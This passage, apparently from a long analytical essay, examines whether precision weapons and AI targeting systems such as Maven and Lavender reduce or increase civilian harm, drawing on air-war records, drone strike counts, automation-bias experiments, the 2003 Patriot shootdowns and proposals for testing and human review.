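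The American attempt to kill Iraq's leaders in 2003 failed in a similar way. Human Rights Watch's *Conduct of the Air War* reports that the United States made 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders and killed none of the intended targets. The four strikes the organisation studied killed 42 civilians. American intelligence located some of the leaders by their satellite phones, which gave a position accurate only to within 100 metres, so a caller could have been anywhere in an area larger than four football pitches. Half of the satellite-guided bombs of the time landed within about six metres of the aimpoint, so more accurate bombs would hardly have helped.

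In that air war, the United States and Britain dropped 29,199 bombs, nearly two-thirds of them guided, and Human Rights Watch found that in most cases the bombing did little harm to civilians. It concluded that the 50 strikes on leaders had probably killed more civilians than any other part of the air campaign. Those strikes used the same air force and the same kinds of bomb as the rest of the war, so most of the difference must have come from something else. The planners had months to study most fixed targets, but they rushed the strikes on leaders, sometimes without a proper estimate of the likely civilian deaths. They also thought the leaders were in crowded neighbourhoods, where any mistake would have been worse.

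The United States probably wouldn't have dropped unguided bombs on those neighbourhoods based on a phone signal, so the strikes on leaders are a plausible example of attacks that commanders made only because they had accurate weapons. The commanders also learned little from the failures. A senior American official told Human Rights Watch that the process for assessing damage was "broken" and couldn't keep up with the fighting.

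### Targets that used to be off-limits

Schmitt writes that greater precision lets armies attack targets they previously had to leave alone because attacking them would have killed too many civilians, especially targets in cities and those with both civilian and military uses. These attacks still tend to harm some civilians, so he concludes that making them possible brings a "net increase in potential harm" to civilians.

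Later in the same paper, he writes that technology has expanded the range of possible targets while preventing a "commensurate increase in civilian impact". The two statements are compatible. If an army attacks twice as many targets and each attack does 40% less harm, total harm rises by 20%, far less than the number of targets. He also writes that total harm might fall, because planners can pick the few targets that matter most and the war may end sooner.

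The planning for Iraq in 2003 shows one way targets become acceptable. American planners used software to find the combination of bomb, fuse, angle and time of day that would destroy a target with the fewest civilian casualties. If the estimate was still above 30 casualties, the defence secretary had to approve the strike. An official told Human Rights Watch that the planners started with more than 11,000 aimpoints, threw many out and "mitigated" many others. That left 24 to 28 targets with high expected casualties, and 20 of them were struck.

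The mitigated targets matter most to the wider-use argument, since some of them probably became acceptable only because a guided bomb could hit them from the right angle at night. But the official didn't say how many did, or how many of those the United States would have bombed anyway with cruder weapons.

Insurgents who live among civilians are a clearer case. Markham and Schmitt (2013), in *Precision Air Warfare and the Law of Armed Conflict*, write that an air force can usually attack them only with advanced precision weapons. These air strikes are additional attacks if the military would otherwise have left the insurgents alone, but they replace other attacks if it would have sent soldiers or used artillery.

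In July 2016, the American government reported that 473 drone strikes outside the main war zones of Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria had killed 64 to 116 civilians between 2009 and 2015. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, put the number at 380 to 801. The official figures work out to between 0.14 and 0.25 civilian deaths per strike, and the Bureau's to between 0.8 and 1.7.

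Total civilian deaths can stay high even when the number killed per strike falls. Strikes in Pakistan more than doubled between 2009 and 2010, while the Bureau's estimate of civilian deaths stayed at very roughly 100 to 200 a year. Each strike killed about half as many civilians on average, but the extra strikes cancelled out most of the gain. The wider-use argument predicts this pattern, although the United States may have expanded the campaign for other reasons, such as the war across the border in Afghanistan.

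Precision weapons can also drive enemy forces to hide among civilians. In 2003, Iraqi forces drove their vehicles next to civilian cars when attack helicopters appeared, and some fighters wore civilian clothes. Schmitt thinks weaker forces turn to such tactics because an attacker with precision weapons can find and destroy them in the open. The tactics put civilians at greater risk even if the attacker is as careful as before.

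### The neutron bomb

The neutron bomb caused a public dispute over whether a less destructive weapon would be easier to use. In June 1977, the Washington Post reported that the United States planned to build neutron warheads for its short-range Lance missiles. They were meant mainly to stop Soviet tanks in an invasion of West Germany. An ordinary nuclear warhead that could stop a column of tanks would also wreck the towns around it. A small neutron warhead would kill the crews but damage a smaller area.

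Critics feared that this would make leaders less reluctant to start a nuclear war, which could escalate to much larger weapons. Egon Bahr, a leading Social Democrat in West Germany, called the bomb a perversion of thought because it seemed to value property above people. The Soviet Union, which had an obvious interest in protecting its tanks, also campaigned against it.

Supporters agreed that NATO would be more willing to use the neutron warhead and considered this the weapon's main advantage. A threat to defend West Germany by destroying it was not very believable. If Soviet leaders thought NATO would use neutron warheads, they might never invade.

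President Carter postponed production in April 1978. President Reagan ordered it in 1981, but the United States kept the warheads at home and never used one in war, so nobody found out which side was right.

Both sides expected a less destructive weapon to make leaders more willing to use it, but they disagreed about whether that willingness would lead to more use. The deterrence argument works best for a weapon that stays in reserve, so it is weaker for drones, which armies at war use every day. But the critics most feared escalation to a much larger nuclear war, and a drone strike on a village carries far less of that risk.

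### When accurate strikes fail

The military scholar Amos Fox argues that precision can increase harm in another way, which he calls the "precision paradox". A strike hits its aimpoint but doesn't achieve its purpose, perhaps because the fighters have left the building. The army strikes again, and civilian deaths accumulate with each attempt.

His main examples are the battles of Mosul in Iraq and Raqqa in Syria, where American-led air forces supported local troops against the Islamic State in 2016 and 2017. In Mosul, the group's fighters dug tunnels between buildings. Each time a guided bomb hit one building, they moved to another. The fighting destroyed more than 40,000 homes. The Pentagon's estimates of civilian deaths range from 320 to 1,400, while several non-governmental organisations put the number at 10,000 to 11,000. In Raqqa, the fighting destroyed 14 of the city's 24 neighbourhoods.

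Repeated strikes make guided bombs less humane than they look, but they don't show that guided bombs are worse than unguided ones. Suppose a guided bomb that hits the right building kills the fighters inside one time in three. The army then needs three bombs on average. If an unguided bomb hits the building only one time in ten and is no more effective when it does, the army needs at least thirty. Counting repeated strikes should therefore make unguided bombs look even worse. Precision raises the total harm only if the army chases fighters whom it would otherwise have left alone or fought in some less destructive way.

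Fox concedes that nobody can test his idea with numbers, because the battle of Mosul can't be fought again with different bombs. He also accepts that the case for precision saving civilians is stronger in counterterrorism than in large battles.

Other factors could explain the destruction. The Islamic State used residents as human shields and forcibly moved some of them into the fighting. The United States kept most of its troops out of Raqqa, and Fox cites RAND, an American think tank, which judged that this shifted risk from American soldiers to the city's civilians. An army with unguided artillery could also keep its troops out of a city and shift the risk to civilians.

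### More targets in Iran

Two law scholars, Jessica Dorsey and Luke Moffett, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) that AI software that searches for patterns in data expands the range of people and objects that armies treat as targets. They say this results in "more targets" but not necessarily more accurate targeting. They point to the American and Israeli war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They put the number of dead civilians at around 1,700 and write that CENTCOM, the American military command for the Middle East, claimed to be generating 1,000 targets an hour.

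The main system, the Maven Smart System, combines data from satellites, drones and other sources, labels possible targets and suggests which forces could strike them. It is not an autonomous weapon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, and a user orders the strike. CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said in March that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", DefenseScoop reported.

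The figure of 1,000 targets an hour is doubtful. It probably comes from a goal that *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) described two years before the war. Army leaders hoped the system would help units make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as to choose them. Army Times shortened this to targets in its headline, *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets per hour*.

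CSIS reports that more than 1,000 targets were struck in the first 24 hours of the war. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's total as more than 13,000 in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. That fits the 300 to 500 a day that Al-Monitor (2026) reports for the period after the first three weeks. At 1,000 an hour, the Americans would have reached the White House's total in about 13 hours. The hourly figure could still be right, because a system can list more targets than aircraft have time to strike, but it is a poor guide to how much force the United States used.

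The number of civilian deaths is better supported, though other counts differ. *Iran Says Nearly Half of Iranians Killed by US-Israeli Bombing Campaign Were Civilians* gives figures from HRANA, an American-based group critical of Iran's government. By 7 April, HRANA had recorded the deaths of 1,701 civilians, 1,221 soldiers and 714 people it had yet to identify. A day later, the Kurdish rights group Hengaw published *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026). Civilians make up 47% of the deaths in HRANA's count and 13% in Hengaw's, mainly because the two groups disagree about how many soldiers died.

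Dividing HRANA's figure by 13,000 does not give a rate of deaths per American strike, because the White House counted only targets struck by the United States, while HRANA's figure includes civilians killed by Israeli strikes. Airwars' *Civilian Harm in Iran after One Month of War* (2026), a summary of a joint report with two other organisations, also combines the victims of both countries, counting at least 1,443 civilians killed by 23 March.

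The deadliest known mistake came on the first day of the war, when an American missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by CENTCOM found that American intelligence maps had not been updated to show the school. Officials blamed human error, but it remains unclear whether AI played any part. As with the Red Cross warehouses, accuracy did not help because the missile was aimed at the wrong building.

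The pace of the attacks in Iran is the best evidence for the wider-use argument. CSIS describes the first day's strikes as a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that in exercises, about 20 people using Maven matched the work of a targeting team that had needed some 2,000 in 2003. If a shortage of analysts used to limit the number of strikes, removing it would lead to more strikes even if commanders trusted the selection of each target no more than before.

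With ten times as many strikes, the risk to civilians per strike would have to fall by 90% to keep the total risk the same. No public figures show whether it did. The United States might also have attacked many of the same targets more slowly without Maven, in which case the software changed the timing of the strikes more than the total risk. Dorsey and Moffett are right that faster targeting can lead to more harm, but the deaths in Iran don't show how much of the harm there came from AI.

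### Guided bombs in place of area bombing

The case for precision weapons looks strongest when they are compared with the bombing of the Second World War. Markham and Schmitt write that destroying a single small target with American B-17 bombers took about 9,000 bombs from 1,500 aircraft. Only half the bombs could be expected to land within a kilometre of the aimpoint, so around 4,500 would have fallen farther away, and in a city many of those would have hit homes.

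The improvement also shows in attacks on armies. In Operation Cobra in Normandy in 1944, American aircraft dropped 14,600 bombs on a German division and destroyed 66 tanks and 11 heavy guns, or about one for every 190 bombs. In the 1991 Gulf War, 9,800 guided weapons destroyed 2,500 tanks, guns and armoured vehicles, or about one for every four weapons. Targets were easier to find in open desert than among the hedges of Normandy, but terrain can hardly explain a nearly fiftyfold difference.

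These figures are good evidence that guided weapons do less damage when an army would have bombed the same target anyway. They are much weaker evidence about modern wars, because area bombing is no longer the likely alternative. Schmitt thinks that a bomb as inaccurate as those of the 1940s would now surely count as indiscriminate. Without guided bombs, a modern air force might have to leave some targets in cities alone.

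The law professor Gabriella Blum argues in *The Paradox of Power* (2019) that liberal democracies have greater power to destroy than ever but fight with more restraint towards civilians than at any time in recent history. She credits a combination of law, social norms and technology. Better weapons make it possible to spare civilians, so the public and lawyers come to expect it, and those expectations encourage armies to buy better weapons.

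If Blum is right, the commander's limit on civilian deaths falls as weapons improve, and wider use becomes less dangerous. The American rule that the defence secretary must approve strikes with high expected casualties fits this view. But Blum says her study is "not an empirical one", and she doesn't try to measure how much of the restraint comes from each cause. She also finds that international law has done little to stop democracies from starting or prolonging wars. An army could therefore become more careful in each attack while its government fights for longer.

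Armies that have precision weapons don't always use them with restraint. Fox finds little difference between how Russia uses guided and unguided weapons in Ukraine, and lists strikes on a maternity hospital, a railway station and a shopping mall.

### Separating precision from other causes

In most of these comparisons, the cases differ in several ways at once. Mosul in 2017 and Normandy in 1944 differ in the enemy, the terrain, the law and what the public would tolerate. Drones complicate the comparison further because they are more selective than most older weapons and also keep their pilots out of danger. In *Drones and Support for the Use of Force*, Walsh and Schulzke (2018) treat these as separate reasons why a government might use force more readily. They explain that weapons which reduce the losses from war leave fewer peaceful settlements that both sides would prefer to fighting.

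Experiments can separate the causes better, at least for public opinion. In an earlier study, Walsh gave Americans different descriptions of a planned attack and asked them to rate their support on a four-point scale. Lawfare describes three of the versions: a raid that would cause about 25 American military casualties, a drone strike that was unlikely to succeed, and a drone strike that would kill civilians. The prospect of civilian deaths reduced support the most.

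Walsh wrote in The American Prospect that drones could make using force easier and perhaps "tempting" for presidents, because the public dislikes military casualties. But he also argued, in an abstract published by beSpacific, that precise weapons make people expect fewer civilian deaths and tolerate them less. Public support could therefore make a drone campaign easier to start, but that support could fall if people learned of civilian deaths. They are less likely to learn of them if the strikes happen in places that journalists can't visit.

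The experiment has limits even as a test of opinion. The version with military casualties described a raid instead of a drone strike, so it changed the type of attack as well as the number of casualties. People may also assume that a government sends drones because a mission is too dangerous for soldiers. Telling them that bad weather was the reason for the choice would reduce this problem. More importantly, the people in the survey were not commanders, and nobody asked them how close to a village they would send a weapon.

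Bales and Mutschler report that Saudi and Emirati aircraft kept more narrowly to military targets in Syria, where they flew under American targeting rules and control, than in Yemen, where the two countries ran their own campaign. In Yemen, more than a third of over 25,000 air raids between 2015 and 2022 hit civilian sites. Attacks on civilians there fell for a time when international scrutiny increased, and rose again when UN monitoring weakened.

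Bales and Mutschler conclude that restraint comes from political systems rather than precision. Their best evidence is the change over time in Yemen, because the war and the enemy stayed the same. The contrast with Syria is weaker evidence, since the two governments had different aims there. The cases make it likely that rules and outside pressure matter a great deal. They can't show that precision has no effect, because the comparison doesn't include a period when the same air forces lacked precise weapons.

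A shortage of guided bombs could provide the missing comparison. Fox notes that armies use up these weapons faster than factories can replace them, and then have to slow down or use unguided ones. Suppose an air force ran short during a war while the enemy and the rules stayed the same. If it stopped attacking targets in towns, guided bombs had probably been making those attacks possible. If it continued the attacks with unguided bombs, the guided ones had probably been saving lives.

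## How people come to trust a machine's choice of target

A commander who sets a limit on expected civilian deaths has to know how often his weapon kills the civilians it encounters. He usually relies on other people's reports or on how earlier attacks seemed to go. If his estimate is too low, he can follow his rule exactly and still kill several times as many civilians as he meant to allow.

Trust in a weapon is justified when it matches the weapon's measured performance in the conditions where it will be used. Trust beyond that is excessive, even if the weapon later works well. A person can justifiably trust a poor weapon if they know how poor it is and keep it away from villages.

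### Believed and true error rates

Suppose again that the commander accepts at most 0.1 expected civilian deaths per attack. If he believes the weapon kills 1% of the civilians within its reach, he will attack with up to 10 of them present. If the true rate is 5%, an attack with 10 present will kill 0.5 civilians on average, five times his limit.

| Error rate he believes | Civilians he will accept nearby | Expected deaths at the true rate of 5% |
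|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 2 | 0.1 |
| 20% | 0.5 | 0.025 |

At the commander's limit, the expected number of deaths is the limit multiplied by the true rate and divided by the rate he believes. A stricter commander who accepts only 0.01 expected deaths kills fewer people, but the same false belief still leads him to cause five times as many expected deaths as his limit allows.

In the bottom row, he thinks the weapon is worse than it is. He stays well within his limit, but he gives up attacks he would have considered acceptable, or makes them with artillery that may kill more civilians.

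### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Experimenters usually test for it by asking people to make a decision, giving them advice, and counting how often they change their minds.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of its tail. In most rounds they then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The suggestion was right or wrong at random.

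People with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice in about 20% of rounds. The figure was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Knowing a little about AI may therefore make people more likely to defer to it than knowing nothing.

Horowitz and Kahn's percentages measure reliance, which is sometimes sensible, and they include people who switched to the right answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) uses the term "overreliance" only for cases where the output is wrong or the person should not have delegated the task.

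A later study separates the two. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier study who were 25 or younger and had been to university. In the easier rounds, participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. Of all trials in these rounds, whether the advice was right or wrong, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and the others in 9%. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the study estimates that when the advice was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the others about 18%.

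Military training may explain the difference, but the cadets also took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar to everyone.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, human or AI, as having "undergone extensive testing and training". Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but "tested" advisers in the experiment were wrong just as often as the others. The cadets couldn't have known that, and it is reasonable to pay attention to testing. Still, a manufacturer could win the same trust just by claiming to have tested its product.

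*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference in a simulation of drone warfare. Participants saw eight images, each marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian, for about two-thirds of a second each. One image then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said which symbol it had carried, heard a robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile.

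The robot's responses were random, and it had introduced itself as fallible. When it disagreed, participants still reversed their answers 58% of the time in the first experiment, which had 135 participants, and 67% of the time in the second, which had 423. Accuracy fell from 72% to 54% in the first and from 65% to 41% in the second. The robot's appearance made little difference. Participants reversed their answers in 68% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65% of those with a plain machine that displayed its responses in a text box.

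The participants were students and members of the public, and the task did not resemble real target identification. Deferring to a partner is also reasonable for someone who barely saw the picture, but participants were wrong to assume that the robot was better. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although they had seen no results.

In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked Australian officer cadets to watch video clips and decide whether to shoot someone. Some clips carried AI-style labels, which could be right or wrong. The labels made no significant difference to the 54 cadets who watched unblurred clips, or to another 27 who watched blurred versions. With so few participants, the researchers could have missed a modest effect.

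People seem to defer most when they can't judge for themselves. A commander who sends an autonomous drone beyond radio range can't see its targets, so he is probably more like Holbrook's participants than like the Australian cadets. But he decides where to send the weapon, and none of these experiments tested that decision.

### The Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the American army's Patriot air-defence system attacked friendly aircraft. SpaceNews reports that in March, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado and killed both crew members. Two days later, a Patriot battery locked on to an American F-16. The following week, a missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

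The battery that shot down the Tornado had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

Friendly aircraft far outnumbered enemy missiles. Brookings cites an official count of nine ballistic missile attacks that Patriot batteries might have had to counter in the first 30 days, compared with 41,000 aircraft sorties. If every flight had passed within range and the system had mistaken only one in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms for nine real attacks.

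Automation bias probably contributed to the deaths, but other failures also made the mistakes more likely to kill. The battery that hit the Tornado was missing its communications equipment, which was still in transit. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. According to Armed Forces Journal, Army researchers warned of "undisciplined automation" and recommended more effective operator control and a fresh look at how much expertise the crews needed.

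The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, still called Patriot's missile defence in the war a "substantial success". A system can be good at hitting missiles and still shoot down friendly aircraft, so a good record against missiles is weak evidence that it will not fire on friendly aircraft.

After the F/A-18 pilot's death, American commanders stopped crews from putting their launchers in fully automatic mode, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile Battery Fought Each Other*.

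### Lavender

Lavender is an Israeli AI system that marks people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. People decide whether to strike, so it isn't an autonomous weapon. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 Magazine and Local Call described its use in Gaza, citing anonymous intelligence officers. *Israel's lethal AI* (Nover) gives the reported number of potential targets as 37,000.

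One officer quoted in Longreads (2024) said that reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp". They normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just enough to make sure the person was male. They reportedly knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

At 20 seconds each, one officer could review all 37,000 people in about 206 hours, or just over five working weeks. If 10% were listed by mistake, that would be 3,700 people. Checking that each person was a man would catch few of these mistakes, because a man with a loose connection to Hamas would pass.

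The army replied that the computer's data is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* likewise says it is a basic principle of the Israeli army that only a commander can decide to use force. The officers agreed that humans approved each strike, but said the approval involved little checking.

Kahn and colleagues challenge the 20-second claim more strongly. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they think the claim that operators had only seconds to decide is probably wrong. They also think the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that human commanders accepted. There are no public records of individual reviews that could settle the matter.

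Both accounts raise doubts about whether automation bias was the main problem. If officers knew about the 10% error rate and approved the targets anyway, they already had a roughly correct idea of the machine's accuracy, and a more accurate error rate would have changed little. They would have needed a lower limit on acceptable wrongful deaths and time to check more than the target's sex.

### How trust outgrows the evidence

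A drone's success where there are few civilians can be mistaken for evidence of how it will perform where there are many. The detector from the earlier example wrongly flags 5% of civilians. Suppose it is used on ten missions, each over a stretch of front line with 198 soldiers and 2 civilians. By the end, it has correctly flagged about 1,780 soldiers but encountered only 20 civilians, and there is a 36% chance that it hasn't flagged any of them. The commander has plenty of evidence that the drone finds soldiers, but almost none about how often it would flag civilians in a town.

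An early run of successes can also make experts less careful. The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those 12, accuracy fell from about 80% to 20% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced. All the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much these increased their reliance on the wrong ones.

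Missing records make the weapon look more accurate than it is. When a drone explodes without sending back video, like those near Bakhmut, its users learn about mistakes only from people who visit the site. If the army hears about only one in five of the civilians its drones wrongly kill, a true error rate of 5% looks like 1%. The same false belief made the commander exceed his limit fivefold, and he could form it even if he honestly counted every report he received.

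Reviewers who rarely see an error may also stop checking carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when people worked with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. If a reviewer checks 50 targets a day and one in a thousand is wrong, they will see a mistake about once a month, and careful checking may seem pointless after weeks of agreeing with the machine.

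Better software can lead reviewers to check its choices less carefully. Suppose the software is wrong about 5% of the targets it selects and reviewers catch half of these mistakes, so 2.5% get through. An upgrade cuts the software's error rate to 2%, but the reviewers relax and catch none of the mistakes. The error rate after review falls only from 2.5% to 2%, although the software's own error rate fell by more than half.

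Pressure for speed makes careful checking harder. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) illustrates this with a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. A team that used to have more than three days to check each target would have less than ten minutes for each in an eight-hour shift.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on AI-assisted pathology, time pressure appeared to make automation bias more severe, because participants moved closer to the AI's wrong answers, but it did not make the bias more frequent. The researchers caution that the result may partly reflect how they simulated time pressure.

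An officer who doubts the machine may still approve its targets to save time or reduce his workload. War on the Rocks (2026) blames institutions that reward speed and apparent certainty, and so narrow a commander's options before he is aware of making a choice. If that is right, warning officers about automation bias won't help much unless they also get fewer targets to review or more people to review them.

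### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust a machine too little. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) called this "algorithm aversion" and found that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform human forecasters. In war, this could lead to more civilian deaths. If one in 20 exposed civilians dies when a drone's filter selects the targets, and one in 10 would die when exhausted soldiers do, an army that goes back to soldiers after one terrible mistake by the filter doubles the civilian deaths in the same attacks.

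Kahn and colleagues cite the Vincennes's attack on the Iranian airliner, which Arkin also discusses, as a case of algorithm aversion. They write that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

The study also counts algorithm aversion, meaning that a person did not follow correct advice, in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the other group's. These figures are probably too high. With 702 people, five easy rounds each, and AI advice in four of the nine versions of a round, about 1,560 trials should have included AI advice. The study has 1,592, which is close to that total, so it seems to include rounds where the advice matched the person's first answer. Someone who was right from the start and kept the answer would then count as averse.

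The best evidence of aversion among soldiers comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study of 2,015 Israeli military personnel by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested its effect in two experiments. Shereshevsky reports that participants approved strikes more readily when they were recommended by a human intelligence officer than by the AI, especially if the strike would cause high collateral damage. More detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias.

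This is evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a computer suggests. But the participants knew they were in a study, and an officer with a long queue of targets may behave differently. Comparing two sources also can't show whether people approved too many strikes from both. According to the abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), explanations reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluations. Reducing aversion helps civilians only if the AI's targets should be approved.

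How much people say they distrust a machine may not predict whether they follow it. In a field study of moral advice to the military, *Robots in the moral loop*, many participants doubted that a robot could understand morality, and none said they had followed it blindly. Holbrook's participants had no explicit evidence that their robot performed well, but they still reversed most of their answers when it disagreed.

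Whether aversion protects civilians depends on what the machine recommends. An officer who rejects a recommendation to strike may save someone the software misidentified, but a crew that ignores a warning that an aircraft is civilian may kill everyone on board.

Some of the Australian cadets' mistakes were of the second kind. Using a model, the researchers estimated that cadets with clear footage chose correctly 94% of the time when a man in military clothing carried a rifle, but only 32% of the time when he carried an unusual-looking camera. Accurate labels did not significantly improve their choices. The cadets also remained confident when they were wrong, so telling them to trust their own eyes would not have solved the problem.

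### Testing, records and training

The most direct remedy is to test the weapon in the kind of place where the army wants to use it. To be 95% confident that it kills fewer than 1% of the civilians it encounters, testers would need to expose it to about 300 civilians without an error. Even a weapon that kills only 0.5% would fail this test 78% of the time, so testers would do better with a larger trial that allows a few errors.

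The 300 civilians would also have to differ from one another. Flying over the same 30 volunteers ten times in good weather is weak evidence of how the software would classify refugees at dusk. An army could fly unarmed drones over inhabited villages on its own side and record whom the software would have attacked. The data would be far more realistic than data from a test range, although people behave differently under fire.

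Test results also go out of date, because any software update can introduce a new error. Armies would need to repeat at least some of the tests after each important change.

If people review the machine's output, the tests should include tired reviewers. In a study of undersea threat detection, *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, participants used automatic cues fairly sensibly but did not perform better with them when alert. Fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms.

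Recording strikes would show whether the weapon performs as well in war as it did in trials. A jammed drone may be unable to send video, and the explosion destroys anything stored on board, so a second drone may have to film the attack or inspect the site soon afterwards. The army wouldn't need to investigate every strike. If one strike in 20 killed a civilian, a random sample of 59 strikes would have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. The sample has to be random, because investigators who visit only the sites that are easiest to reach will tend to miss strikes in villages that the enemy still holds.

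Someone also has to tell commanders the results. A useful report of the error rate would include how many civilians the weapon encountered, where, how many it wrongly attacked, and which version of the software it used. The label "extensively tested" includes none of this, yet it influenced the cadets. Armies have one good reason for secrecy, because an enemy who learned exactly how the software recognises civilians could pose as civilians. But armies could keep those details secret and still give commanders the error rates.

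Training probably helps people resist a machine's wrong advice. The cadets' resistance is encouraging, but the study couldn't establish that training caused it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* tested a simple warning, which did little while people were receiving the AI's advice. Participants classified samples of coloured cells with a simulated AI that was wrong about one type. Warned participants made errors on 32% of those samples, compared with 35% for unwarned participants and 4% for people working without AI. The warning helped more after the AI's advice stopped, when warned participants made errors on 15% of those samples and unwarned participants on 24%.

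Holbrook and colleagues suggest making people think before they receive the machine's advice. That may not be enough, because their participants had already committed to an answer, with as much time as they wanted, and still reversed it most of the time when the machine disagreed. They also suggest giving the advice only on request, which might work better.

How an organisation uses a machine matters as well as how it trains individuals. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the Army's use of Patriot with the Navy's use of Aegis, and concludes that organisations can use the same tools in very different ways. The ban on fully automatic mode after the 2003 shootdowns changed how the Army used Patriot, without relying on each operator to resist the machine's suggestions.

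More feedback could also make people more averse to using AI. In the *Training and AI Aversion* experiment, trained experts accepted AI advice slightly more than others, but cut their reliance more sharply after seeing the AI underperform. A commander who watches a video of a drone killing a child may switch to artillery that kills more children where he can't see it. He should see the drone's error rate beside the record of the weapon he would use instead.

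Commanders could also allow for limited evidence by assuming the worst error rate reasonably consistent with the tests. If a drone has met 20 civilians and harmed none, its true error rate could still be about 14%. A commander with a limit of 0.1 expected civilian deaths would attack only where he expects fewer than 0.7 civilians. If the drone had met 300 varied civilians in a realistic trial and harmed none, he could attack where he expects up to 10. An army that wanted to use the drone in busier places would have to test it there first.

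## What human judgement adds and where it fails

Even a thoroughly tested drone will sometimes select the wrong person. Many people want a human to judge each strike, either because a human might catch some of these mistakes or because they think no machine should make the selection.

A pilot with a live video link can look at a particular person and decide whether to kill him now. An autonomous weapon removes only that judgement. Its users still make others before launch, when they choose the area, the target profile and the length of the attack.

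### Before launch and at the strike

| What could go wrong | Judgement before launch | Judgement at the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Old records list a clinic as a barracks | Can catch it, if someone checks the records | Often misses it, because many buildings look alike from above |
| Villagers have come home since the last surveillance flight | Misses it | Can catch it |
| A soldier raises his hands | Misses it | Can catch it, if the picture is clear |
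| A series of attacks is killing more civilians than expected | Can catch it, if someone keeps count | Misses it, because the pilot sees one strike at a time |

Planners may have days, several sources of intelligence and a lawyer, but their information is out of date by the time the drone arrives. A pilot has current information, but only a few seconds and one small picture to judge from. Both can make some of the same mistakes. Better records would have shown that the building in Minab was a girls' school, and a camera over the playground might have shown it too.

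How much a pilot adds also depends on the base rate. In the earlier village example, the software flagged 18 soldiers and 9 civilians. Suppose a pilot reviews each of them and rejects two-thirds of the civilians and one in nine of the soldiers. The drones then attack 16 soldiers and 3 civilians, so the pilot saves 6 civilians and lets 2 soldiers go. On the front line, where the software flagged 178 soldiers and 0.1 civilians, the same pilot would let about 20 soldiers go and save 0.07 civilians. The main reason to have a pilot there is to protect soldiers who are surrendering or wounded.

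### Noticing a surrender or a child

A person can notice things that nobody thought to include in a target profile. Human Rights Watch gives the example of two children playing with toy guns near a soldier while their frightened mother runs after them, shouting. A human soldier could recognise that the children are playing and their mother is afraid, but software might detect only two armed people and a third person running.

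Heller replies that this is mostly a matter of recognising objects, since the soldier may not shoot if the guns are plainly toys. He cites a commercial system that recognises some weapons, such as semi-automatic assault rifles, nearly 95% of the time. That figure doesn't help much, because it doesn't measure how often the system mistakes a toy for a rifle. He concedes that a human would understand the scene better if the toys looked real and the mother shouted nothing clear.

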